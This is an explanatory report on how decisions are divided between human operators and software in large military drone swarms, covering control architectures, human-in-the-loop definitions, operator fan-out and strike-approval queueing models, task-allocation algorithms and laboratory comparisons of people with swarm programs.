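# Machine and human decision-making in the control of large military drone swarms

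## What a drone swarm is and which decisions it involves

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another through software. A person, called the operator, assigns tasks to the group as a whole. Armed forces are developing swarms to search large areas, overwhelm air defences and attack from several directions at once. Swarms are also attractive because they could need fewer people per aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large remotely piloted American aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. In a swarm, one operator would control many drones, which is possible only because software takes over decisions that pilots would otherwise make. A machine's autonomy is its capacity to carry out a function without human input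 once someone has started it. Autonomy varies by function, so a drone may hold formation by itself but still depend on a person to identify a vehicle.

### Swarms, salvos and light shows

There is no generally accepted definition of a drone swarm. Some experts count two drones as a swarm, while others require at least forty. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, requires three. Most writers care more about coordination than about numbers. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines a swarm by the communication and coordination among its drones, and suggests the term "proto-swarm" for an attack by many drones that lack these.

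By that standard a light show is not a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones did not interact. Most mass attacks are not swarms either. Russia launches Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed attack drones, at Ukraine by the hundred, and each drone's route is stored in its memory before take-off. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* notes that strategists sometimes call such a launch a "rudimentary swarm". In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov calls a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes a large salvo. They come closer to a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. Veselov also describes a middle case, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating, so all the intelligence is in the planning.

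In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026), Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, says that Russia launches hundreds of drones together but has not achieved swarming. After 200 kilometres, the drones arrive at different times, which gives the defenders time to react.

Some definitions are much stricter. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) does not count 500 drones as a swarm if one operator directs them all and they cannot replan together, even if they avoid collisions and pick nearby enemies by themselves. Bates and Quick work commercially on the distributed computing that they say a true swarm requires, so they have an interest in the strict definition. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, proposes a broader definition that covers any formation of multiple vehicles that display coordinated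 behaviour towards an objective. Its reason is that someone defending against an approaching group cannot see how its members coordinate. This definition suits a defender but is too broad for judging who makes the decisions, since it would include the light show.

### Centralised and decentralised control

Under centralised control, one planner, on the ground or aboard one of the drones, collects the state of every drone, computes a plan for all of them and sends each its instructions. Under decentralised control, each drone computes its own next move. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes this as a loop of four steps. A drone reads its position and speed from its sensors, exchanges these readings with other drones, calculates the differences in distance and velocity, and derives its flight command from those differences and its goals. Drones can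 share out jobs in a similar way, by voting or by bidding in an auction.

Centralised control is more predictable than decentralised control because one program sets every route, so engineers can rehearse a mission, repeat it and certify it. In a decentralised swarm, the operator sets the task and the drones work out how to do it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting the group's behaviour from the rules that individual drones follow. A central planner also tends to find better plans, because it can use information about the whole situation. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) measured this difference in simulation. In the easiest of four settings, the best decentralised controller took a median of 101 time steps to complete 95% of a formation, against 94 for a central planner with complete information. In the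 hardest setting, the best decentralised controller took 183 steps and the central planner took 100, while a basic auction method succeeded in only 5% of runs.

The largest drone fleets in the air are centrally controlled, although *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) says that delay grows in proportion to the number of drones under central control and stays constant when drones communicate only with their neighbours. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, says central control can handle several thousand aircraft. He has built both kinds of swarm and runs a company that makes drone-show software. His team's decentralised flocks reached 50 to 100 real quadcopters, and 5,000 only in simulation, because the interactions between drones become hard to predict as numbers rise. Drones that exchange their planned paths also generate more radio traffic, and *Contingency Model-based Control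 (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) warns that decentralised methods can scale poorly or lose their formal safety guarantees. However, drone shows are probably easier to control centrally than military swarms, because their routes are ready before take-off and nobody is shooting at them.

Resistance to jamming is the best argument for decentralisation. A central planner cannot direct a drone it cannot reach, and losing the planner can cripple the swarm unless another drone takes over by a fixed rule, such as the lowest tail number. Its radio link can also reveal the operator's position. Decentralised drones need only short-range links, and some designs do without any. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) points out that a swarm without such links is immune to jamming of its communications but coordinates less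 efficiently. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich nevertheless prefer central control with backup planners for high-stakes missions, and say in their abstract that it is better on every measure. However, their table rates decentralised control higher for fault tolerance and robust communication, and the ratings are summaries of other literature rather than measurements.

Many designers now combine the two. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose a swarm that runs centrally while conditions allow and decentralises, region by region, when they do not. They compare two costs:

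- central control: J_C = E_C + w·S
- decentralised control: J_D = E_D + γΦ

E_C is the ordinary burden of carrying out the central plan, S lists the current stresses (jamming, scarce bandwidth, a group out of radio range) and w gives their weights. E_D reflects the poorer solutions that local rules produce, and γΦ represents the later work of reconciling the group's records with the centre's. A region decentralises when J_C exceeds J_D by a set margin. It returns to central control at a different threshold, which stops it from switching rapidly between the two modes.

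### The decisions in one mission

Imagine 100 small drones that fly at 20 metres per second, search 20 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers, and attack those they find. The times below are rough estimates for this case.

| Decision | Time available | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and avoiding collisions | Under a second | Own position and speed, those of neighbours, obstacles, wind |
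| Dividing the search area | Seconds to minutes, and again after each loss | Every drone's position, battery and sensors; ground already covered |
| Recognising objects | A few seconds per object | Sensor images; reference examples of launchers and of similar vehicles |
| Choosing a target | Seconds to minutes if it can move, hours if it cannot | Identity, location, military value, people and buildings nearby, orders |
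| Permitting force | Until the target moves or the opportunity passes | All of the above, with the rules of engagement and the law |
| Assessing the result | Minutes, before sending another drone | Images of the target after the strike |
| Stopping | Until impact | News that something has changed and a working link, or a rule set beforehand |

Two of these drones flying head-on approach each other at 40 metres per second, so when they are 20 metres apart they have half a second to avoid a collision. Zhou and Hunt note that in a widely spread swarm, sending data to a central planner and getting a command back can take longer than a drone has to react to an obstacle or a gust, and the data are out of date when they arrive. Vásárhelyi prefers central control but would leave last-moment collision avoidance to the individual drone.

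Task allocation, the decision about which drone does which job, is usually less urgent. Each drone is initially assigned a fifth of a square kilometre, and if one crashes, a few seconds' delay before its neighbours take over its share does little harm. Delay matters more when a sudden discovery requires action before the planner's next update.

At about 20 metres per second, a drone that sees 100 metres of ground ahead has about five seconds to recognise a stationary object before passing it. A hundred video streams would also compete with the swarm's coordination messages for bandwidth, and *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that high-definition video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres. Designers therefore have good reason to run recognition on the drone and send back only selected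 images, so the operator's judgement depends on what the software selects.

Choosing a target requires more than recognizing an object. Software may correctly label a vehicle as a launcher, but the vehicle may be beside a hospital, or another drone may have already wrecked it. Much of the information needed for this choice comes from intelligence gathered before launch. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop swarm software used in Ukraine, warn in *NATO Drones* that there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence once communications start to fail.

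An operator does not need to authorize force at machine speed. If a launcher will stay in place for ten minutes, the operator has most of that time to decide, however fast the drones can compute. Assessing the damage takes even longer, because a drone that explodes on its target cannot film the result and another drone must fly over to record it.

The decision to stop an attack has the tightest deadline. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration by the company Auterion in which five quadcopters flew the last 200 metres to a tank by themselves. At the speed of the imagined mission, that distance takes ten seconds, and in that time someone would have to notice a problem, decide to stop the attack and get a signal through. The software can include a rule for when no signal arrives. US policy, as summarised in the Congressional Research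 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, or else to break it off or seek the operator's input.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon system's use of force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can use force by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it uses force and nobody can intervene. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action, though official definitions differ.

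These phrases work better for single functions than for whole weapons, although people often apply them to the latter. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call a function "in the loop" if it cannot proceed without a person's decision. The imagined swarm can then have several arrangements at once. Collision avoidance runs with the human out of the loop, because nobody could step in fast enough. The operator is on the loop for the division of the search area, which they watch on a map and can redraw. The operator may also be on the loop for recognition, correcting labels, but stays in the loop for permission to strike. In the final approach, the operator may be on the loop while the link holds and out of it afterwards. Fink and Westlake describe such a mixture in Ukraine, where software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, and the operator confirms the target and decides whether to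 engage.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also count an operator as on the loop if they only set limits beforehand, within which the system will decide. Under the definition above, that operator is out of the loop once the drones have left, because they can no longer stop the system. Depending on the definition used, the same weapon can sound more or less supervised than it is.

They also think, unlike Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, that having a human in the loop is virtually impossible under decentralised control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a decentralised swarm in which a person chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the drones decide among themselves which of them will carry it out, based on distance and payload. This swarm has a human in the loop if the term is applied to each function separately, provided that the person's approval can reach the swarm.

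### What one authorisation covers

Human authorisation is a person's decision to permit a use of force, and its scope can vary widely. If the swarm finds twelve launchers and each authorisation covers one target, the operator makes twelve decisions and can look at each launcher. The US research programme CODE worked roughly this way. The aircraft recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data.

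An authorisation may instead cover one attack, however many drones take part. In the Auterion demonstration, the operator marked five points on the image of the tank and pressed a single button. The operator still saw the target, but made only one decision to release all five drones. An attack can also include several targets. The US definition of a weapon with a human in the loop covers "specific target groups" as well as individual targets, provided that an operator has selected them.

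The broadest scope is a bounded mission, in which a person approves an area, a period and a kind of target before the software has found any. When the US Air Force tested 103 small Perdix drones, planners first asked for a flight plan for each one and had to get used to supplying a "box" of airspace instead. Perdix was a surveillance test, but a box can also limit the use of force. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target by itself, using a map a person had drawn. A person authorised the use of force, but the drone still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because the software chose what to hit.

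Public descriptions of drone swarms often leave the scope of human control vague. Veselov, in Militarnyi, writes that the operator of Styx, a Ukrainian system, defines the mission and the target area, while the drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves. Readers can't tell from this description whether a human must approve each strike separately.

### What a fair comparison would need

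Comparing how well software and people make one of these decisions requires giving both the same task and the same information, and measuring their success in the same way.

It is hard to give human-only and machine-only groups the same task. One person flying a hundred drones by joystick would lose to almost any program, so that comparison would not be useful. A serious human-only group would be a hundred pilots under a commander, or one person with a fleet small enough to manage. The size of that fleet depends on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance.

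When decision-makers have different information, a difference in their results can look like a difference in skill. In the formation simulation, the central planner had complete information and the decentralised controllers did not, so its lead reflects the value of that information as well as the quality of its planning. The same problem would arise in a trial that gave software exact coordinates and people a blurred video. The measure of success also matters. Scoring on speed alone may favour software, but people could come out ahead if strikes on the wrong vehicle also counted against the score.

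A full trial would run people alone, software alone and the two together through the same scenarios. Most published trials lack a human-only or a machine-only group. Research on swarms grew out of robotics, where researchers usually compare algorithms with other algorithms. The formation study, for example, compared eight controllers, none of them human. As Verbruggen (2021) observed in *Drone swarms*, tests outside the laboratory are few and simplified. In one of her examples, a December 2020 test in the US military's Golden Horde programme used only two weapons equipped for swarming and bombed the wrong target. No crew flew the same mission for comparison, so it is unknown whether people would have done better. Similarly, a successful demonstration shows that a system can do a job at least once, but not how often it would fail or how a human team would have done.

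## Theoretical limits on human attention and the advantages of computed coordination

Two bodies of theory help explain which decisions in a swarm suit people and which suit software. Research on human-robot interaction estimates how many robots one person has enough attention to supervise. Optimisation, a branch of mathematics, provides methods for dividing jobs among many drones as efficiently as possible. Both rely on simplifying assumptions, so they describe the best possible performance, not how real operators or swarms perform.

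### The fan-out formula

Researchers calculate a person's fan-out from two durations. After an operator instructs a robot and turns away, the robot works acceptably for a while, until it meets an obstacle or runs out of instructions. That period is its neglect time, NT. The time the operator then spends getting it going again is the interaction time, IT. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT/(IT + NT). Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

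FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If each drone can work alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of attention, an operator can help 12 others while one works alone. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can control, is therefore 120/10 + 1 = 13. A drone flown by joystick has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out is 1.

Measured fan-out can be low. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remotely operated robots in urban search and rescue, reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. By the fan-out formula, one robot took up about 43% of a person's attention with planning and 60% without it. Interaction is mostly mental work and hard to time directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure fan-out and the time robots stay active, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort.

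The formula overestimates the limit if interaction time grows with the fleet, and Olsen and Goodrich think it does. Interaction includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning that plan into commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through. If each additional drone adds half a second to the ten-second interaction, the limit in the example drops from 13 drones to 9. Software can save some of this time by pointing to the robot that most needs help, but the operator may then need longer to understand the problem because they do not know why the software picked that robot.

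In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues use neglect times to predict how a team of robots will perform, but only under certain assumptions about the robots' independence from one another. Those assumptions would fail if, for example, one stalled drone blocked the route of five others.

Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. An operator who distrusts the drones in the example might return to each one after 50 seconds instead of 120, which cuts fan-out from 13 to 6. An operator who trusts them too much returns late and finds them idle. In the paper's tests, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. More capable drones raise the theoretical limit,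 but the operator benefits only after learning to leave them alone for longer.

### Waiting for the operator

Two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that a drone has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the resulting waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 20 seconds reduces the limit in the example from 13 drones to 120/(10 + 20) + 1 = 5.

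To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each person had one of four levels of software assistance, ranging from a table of times and next actions to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits averaged 264 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed and 35 seconds for problems in a queue. In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of assistance. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated system, because its operators also failed to notice problems.

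These percentages are rough because only three people used each level of assistance and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The formula may also overstate the effect of queues, since it counts a drone's whole wait against the operator even if the operator spends that time helping another drone. Waits get longer as a fleet grows, so a wait measured with four aircraft is a poor basis for calculating the limit for 100.

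### One command for many drones

One person can still direct 100 drones as a group. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify an operator's tasks by how the effort grows with the number of robots, n, using computer scientists' notation for algorithms. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten drones as for a hundred, or O(1). Setting a route for each drone separately takes effort in proportion to their number, or O(n). Effort grows faster still, or O(>n), if the operator has to coordinate the drones by hand, such as by timing their routes so that they all attack at the same moment, because a change to one route can require changes to the others.

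The fan-out formula counts things that need separate attention. If 100 drones can divide an area and avoid each other by themselves, the operator has only one thing to look after. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) suggests letting the operator "paint" a region on a digital map and leaving the drones to arrange their own patrols and recharging. Two experiments reviewed in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) support the idea. One found that the number of instructions people gave did not change significantly with the size of the swarm, and the other found the same for their workload.

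This saving lasts only as long as the operator can treat the swarm as one unit. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) points out that the effort starts to grow again when the operator has to split the swarm and give its parts different orders. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that people need group commands to run large teams, but lose some of their ability to see and direct individual robots when they use them. Some swarms also perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence.

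### Why approvals form a queue

Group commands do not help with decisions that a person has to make separately for each target, and Sycara and Lewis list approving targets among the O(n) tasks. An operator can send out 100 drones with one command, but a larger swarm finds more objects and sends back more requests. Suppose each drone reports a possible missile launcher once every 20 minutes on average, counting false alarms. Eighty drones then produce four requests a minute, 100 produce five and 120 produce six.

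The operator works through these requests one at a time, like a cashier with a line of customers. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe an earlier model of this kind for people supervising unmanned vehicles. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check the output of AI systems:

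mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. The formula applies to a single reviewer and requests that arrive at random, at a steady average rate. Suppose a review takes 10 seconds on average and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Then c² is 1 and the middle term drops out. The total delay is the wait plus the review time.

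| Requests per minute | Drones | Reviewer busy | Mean wait | Mean total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 67% | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 100 | 83% | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 6 or more | 120 or more | All the time | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 80 drones to 100 doubles the delay, although it increases the work by only a quarter, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer cannot save idle time for when several arrive together. At six requests a minute, the reviewer has no spare time to clear a backlog. The fan-out formula gives almost the same limit. With a neglect time of 1,200 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, one person can handle 121 drones.

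The practical limit is probably lower. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time, which here would mean handling more than 4.2 requests a minute. Hussein and colleagues report that people can take up to seven seconds to return to a task after an interruption. If every request took the reviewer seven extra seconds, they could handle only about 3.5 a minute.

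The delays also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 10 seconds, the mean total delay would be 20 seconds at four requests a minute and 35 seconds at five. If some vehicles were quick to judge and others took a long time, so that c² was 4, the mean delays would be 60 and 135 seconds respectively. Requests that came in bursts, for instance when the swarm reached a convoy, would lengthen the waits further.

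An overloaded queue takes time to build up. If requests arrive at eight a minute and a reviewer can handle six, the backlog reaches 20 after ten minutes, and a new request then waits about 200 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a launcher staying in place for another ten minutes, but not for one that is driving away. The calculation also assumes that drones keep searching while their requests wait. If each drone circled over its find instead, the queue could never be longer than the number of drones, but the search would gradually stop.

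### Ways to shorten the queue

A second reviewer makes a large difference. Two people sharing a queue of six requests a minute would answer in about 13 seconds on average, and their limit would be 12 requests a minute. The second person adds capacity because each can judge targets without the other. If both had to examine every target, the second would add none.

Batching lets one authorisation cover several targets. If launchers appeared in groups of three and a person could judge a group in 15 seconds, six launchers a minute would become two requests a minute, with a mean total delay of 30 seconds. The operator would then spend five seconds on each launcher instead of ten. That is reasonable if the three are parked together in an open field, because the operator needs to check the surroundings only once, but if they are in three different streets, each location is checked less thoroughly.

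The order in which operators handle requests can also affect their accuracy. In experiments with simulated rescue robots, Sycara and Lewis found that operators made fewer false identifications of victims when the interface directed them to the quickest repair than when it showed faults in order of arrival. With targets, however, the obvious cases are the quickest to judge, so operators following this order would reach the doubtful ones last.

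Another option is to replace approval with a veto, so that the drones attack after a set time unless the operator objects. Saffre and colleagues cite research in which operators performed better with a veto than when they had to consent to each action. A veto removes the delay, but it doesn't give the operator any more time. If eight requests a minute arrive and each takes ten seconds to check, at least two a minute will go ahead unchecked.

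A reviewer can also simply check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is the rational response to a growing queue, since every second spent on one item delays all the others. The reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk items through without looking at them and spends less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo write the chance that an item contains an error the reviewer has missed as

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

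where r is the review time, p0 is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose that 20% of requests are wrong, that no review could detect the error in 2% of them, and that κ is 0.2 per second. After ten-second reviews, 4.4% of requests contain a missed error, and after five-second reviews 8.6% do. At five requests a minute, halving the review time cuts the mean delay from 60 seconds to about 9, but nearly doubles the missed errors.

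The model describes office work, in which a missed error comes back later as extra work for the same team. Extra work cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle, so a military reviewer has a stronger reason to accept the delay that review causes.

### Task allocation as a calculation

Task allocation is better suited to software, because a computer can often calculate the best answer. In the simplest version, each drone has to fly to a different site and survey it. Every pairing of a drone with a site has a cost, such as flying time in minutes, and the aim is to find the set of pairings with the lowest total. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Here is a case with two drones:

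| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 | 2 |
| Drone B | 2 | 9 |

Pairing drone A with site 1 gives the best (lowest) score, but it leaves drone B with site 2, for a total of 1 + 9 = 10. Sending A to site 2 and B to site 1 gives a total of only 2 + 2 = 4. Taking the best pair first, which computer scientists call a greedy method, fails here because it does not account for what is left for the other drone.

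With two drones and two sites, a person can see the better assignment at once. With ten of each, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible assignments, and with 20 of each there are about 2.4 billion billion.

Software can find the best assignment without trying them all. The Hungarian method, which the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, uses the fact that subtracting the same amount from every cost in a row or column does not change which assignment is best. Subtracting 1 from drone A's row and 2 from drone B's row leaves costs of 0 and 1 for A, and 0 and 7 for B. Subtracting 1 from the column for site 2 then leaves 0 and 0 for A, and 0 and 6 for B. Sending A to site 2 and B to site 1 now has a total cost of zero. No cost in the table is negative, so no other assignment can have a lower total cost. The amounts subtracted, 1 + 2 + 1, add up to the assignment's original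 cost of 4. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, so 100 drones need about a million steps, which take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

The problem becomes much harder if each drone visits several sites in turn, because the time and energy needed to reach a site then depend on where the drone was before. Two drones that share ten sites have about 40 million possible plans, and no known method finds the best plan quickly in every large case. Planners usually accept a good plan that they can compute in time.

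Auctions suit swarms because drones can run them without a central planner. In a simple auction, the drone that needs the least time for a site wins it and keeps it. This repeats the greedy mistake, since drone A wins site 1 and leaves drone B with a site that takes it 9 minutes. Better auctions use prices. Drone A saves only one minute by taking site 1 instead of site 2, so it bids at most 1 for site 1, while drone B saves seven minutes and can bid up to 7. B wins site 1, A takes site 2, and the total is again 4 minutes. With n drones and a smallest bid increment of ε, the total comes within n × ε of the best possible. But the drones have to exchange messages, and Sycara and Lewis report that communication slows some coordination systems prohibitively as teams grow. They note that sub-teams of a very large group can still coordinate when the whole group cannot.

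Learned methods train a neural network on many simulated missions until it can propose an assignment directly from the positions of the drones and the sites. Most of the computing happens before the mission, so the network can respond quickly even to problems too complicated for exact methods. There is usually no guarantee of how close its answer is to the best one, and it may do badly in situations unlike those in its training.

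Software's main advantage in assigning drones to sites is that it can handle the size of the problem. One hundred drones and 100 sites make 10,000 possible pairings, and their relative merits change whenever a drone crashes or the wind shifts. A computer can redo the whole calculation each time, while a person would probably repair only the part of the plan that had obviously failed.

### Where the computed answer fails

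A computed assignment is the best one only for the objective and input values that someone gave the software. Suppose two drones have to survey two sites. Drone A needs 1 minute to reach site 1 and 5 to reach site 2, while drone B needs 5 and 8. Sending A to site 1 and B to site 2 gives the lowest total flight time, 9 minutes, but B arrives only after 8 minutes. Swapping the sites raises the total to 10 minutes, but both drones arrive after 5. The first assignment saves battery power and the second finishes the survey sooner, so someone has to decide which matters more. An attack involves harder choices of this kind, because the planner has to weigh the value of each target against the loss of drones and the risk to civilians.

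Software may also optimize a proxy rather than the real goal. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of judging a robot by how fast it approaches its destination, when it may be heading into a dead end. They also describe software that directs the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. If one robot has a broken wheel, the software will keep directing the operator to it, although the best decision may be to abandon it. Neglect time can also mislead, because an engineer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower.

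Improving one part of a plan can make another part worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software suggested schedule changes to relieve busy periods, but following them sometimes created conflicts elsewhere. Operators with this version spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked other problems. In the busier sessions, their aircraft waited in queues significantly longer than those of operators whose software acted by itself unless they vetoed it.

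The plan that looks best on old data can be the worst for the drones' actual positions. In the first example, the software sends drone A to site 2 and drone B to site 1. If drone B has drifted and is now 9 minutes from site 1 and 2 minutes from site 2, this plan has a total flight time of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes, while the greedy plan would have taken 1 + 2 = 3 minutes. A faster computer would not help, because the error is in the reported position. If the two drones lose contact during an auction, each may record itself as the winner of site 1, and no drone will go to site 2.

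An enemy can deliberately make the calculation fail. If the drones always attack the target that is easiest to reach, a few decoys near their route could draw them away from the real launchers, and replanning does not help while the software still counts the decoys as targets. Choosing at random among several good plans makes a swarm harder to predict but somewhat less efficient. Swarms that run on local rules have another weakness. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers fix the behaviour of these swarms in advance and that people find it difficult to change during a mission. Decoys would also burden the operator. In the approval example with 100 drones, one extra false alarm a minute would overload the reviewer.

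Several of these failures are reasons to keep a person involved. Kolling and colleagues argue that an operator can notice when the software is doing badly, may have information the swarm lacks, and can tell the swarm when the mission's goals change. All of this depends on a working link, and jamming that stops the drones from coordinating may also cut them off from the operator.

### What only experiments can settle

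The formulas depend on inputs that theory cannot provide. The ten-second review is an assumption, and nobody can derive from theory how long a trained officer needs to judge a blurred image of a vehicle beside a house. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) considers it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm. Researchers also have to measure workload, as they have done in US field exercises with over 100 robots.

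The queue model also does not predict whether the reviewer's decisions are correct. An operator who approved every request after two seconds would have almost no queue but would probably catch very few errors. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula for missed errors describes how accuracy might improve with more review time, but its values for a particular reviewer and kind of image have to come from tests that include known mistakes.

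The mathematics of task allocation establishes how good a plan can be, but not how far short of the best plan a human planner would fall. People can group nearby sites by eye, and their plans may be only slightly worse than the best one. They may even outperform the software when the values it uses to score plans are wrong, if they have information that it lacks.

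## Laboratory experiments with operators and simulated swarms

Simulated swarms let researchers give dozens of people the same mission and then repeat it with software alone. More often, researchers vary the interface, the number of robots or the image quality, and measure how well people cope.

### People and algorithms on the same missions

The most direct comparison is a 2013 experiment reported in *Human-Swarm Interaction* by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues. In five-minute missions, 32 people, most of them students, used 50 to 200 simulated robots to collect points. A new object worth 1 to 50 points appeared on the map about every four seconds. Robots close to an object collected its points gradually, and the points drained away while no robot was near. The robots had to stay in contact with a base station through a chain of other robots, and walls blocked the links.

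Participants used one of two control methods. With selection control, they drew a box around some robots and gave them an order, such as to stop, spread out or move to a point. With beacon control, they placed markers on the map, and any robot that came within range of a marker followed its order.

Kolling and colleagues also tested several programs on the same missions. In the simplest, the robots moved at random and turned when they hit something, as they would have done without orders from an operator. A second program added seeking, so that a robot moved towards any object it sensed. The most advanced programs used potential fields, in which each robot calculates imaginary forces that push it away from walls and other robots. The table gives the average share of the available points that each method collected with 100 robots.

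| Environment | People, selection | People, beacons | Random motion | Random motion with seeking | Potential fields (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 73–75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 51–53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 53–60% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 40–42% |
| Obstacles and corridors, no map | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 56–61% |

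On open ground, participants would have scored higher by leaving the robots alone. Random motion spreads robots quickly there, and the seeking program responds to every object as soon as a robot senses it. Kolling and colleagues estimate that an operator would need about 225 actions per mission to use beacons to imitate the seeking program. Participants averaged 39 orders with beacons and 56 with selection.

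Walls changed the result because random motion is a poor way to find doorways. The seeking program scored 56% lower in the corridors than on open ground, and people using selection scored 28% lower. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapted better to complex environments. People's scores did fall by less, but they also started lower. On the last three maps in the table, their results did not differ significantly from those of the two random-motion programs. The potential fields beat them on every map, so the poor result with obstacles applies to a program designed for open ground and not to automation in general.

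The comparison is also less fair to the human operators than it appears. Kolling and colleagues deliberately left seeking out of the participants' controls, to imitate a mission the designers had not foreseen. Participants therefore had to send robots to each object by hand, while the programs they were compared with were written for exactly this task. Operators might have done much better if they could have left seeking to the software and concentrated on spreading the robots through the building, but no group tried this.

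Practice also mattered. An experienced operator who had helped to develop the system collected 64% of the points in the two rooms and 60% in the corridors using selection, more than any program averaged on those maps. The same operator scored 72% on open ground, slightly below the potential fields, and 50% on the map with no plan, clearly below them. These were single runs by an insider, so they are only weak evidence that a person could match the programs.

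Larger swarms were harder for people to control. Kolling and colleagues made each robot less capable as they added more, so that the swarm's total capability stayed about the same. The programs scored about the same at every size. Between 50 and 200 robots, people's scores on the fitted trend lines fell by about 18% with selection and 32% with beacons. Participants gave no more orders to the larger swarms, but each order covered more robots, which made their control less precise. A command that takes the same effort for any number of drones can still become less accurate as the number grows.

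### Waiting for the swarm to settle

Waiting between commands can help a swarm because a new command may interrupt something useful the swarm is doing. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced this idea, called neglect benevolence, and tested it in an experiment in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012).

It can arise when an operator orders three robots to head towards 90 degrees, but errors in their sense of direction make them choose 60, 90 and 150 degrees. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. If the robots are in a line and sense only those next to them, the difference between the headings of the two end robots halves each time, from 90 degrees to about 11 after six seconds. A new order after two seconds would bring new errors, and the averaging would have to start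 again. If the operator waits, the robots come to agree, but on a heading of about 99 degrees instead of 90.

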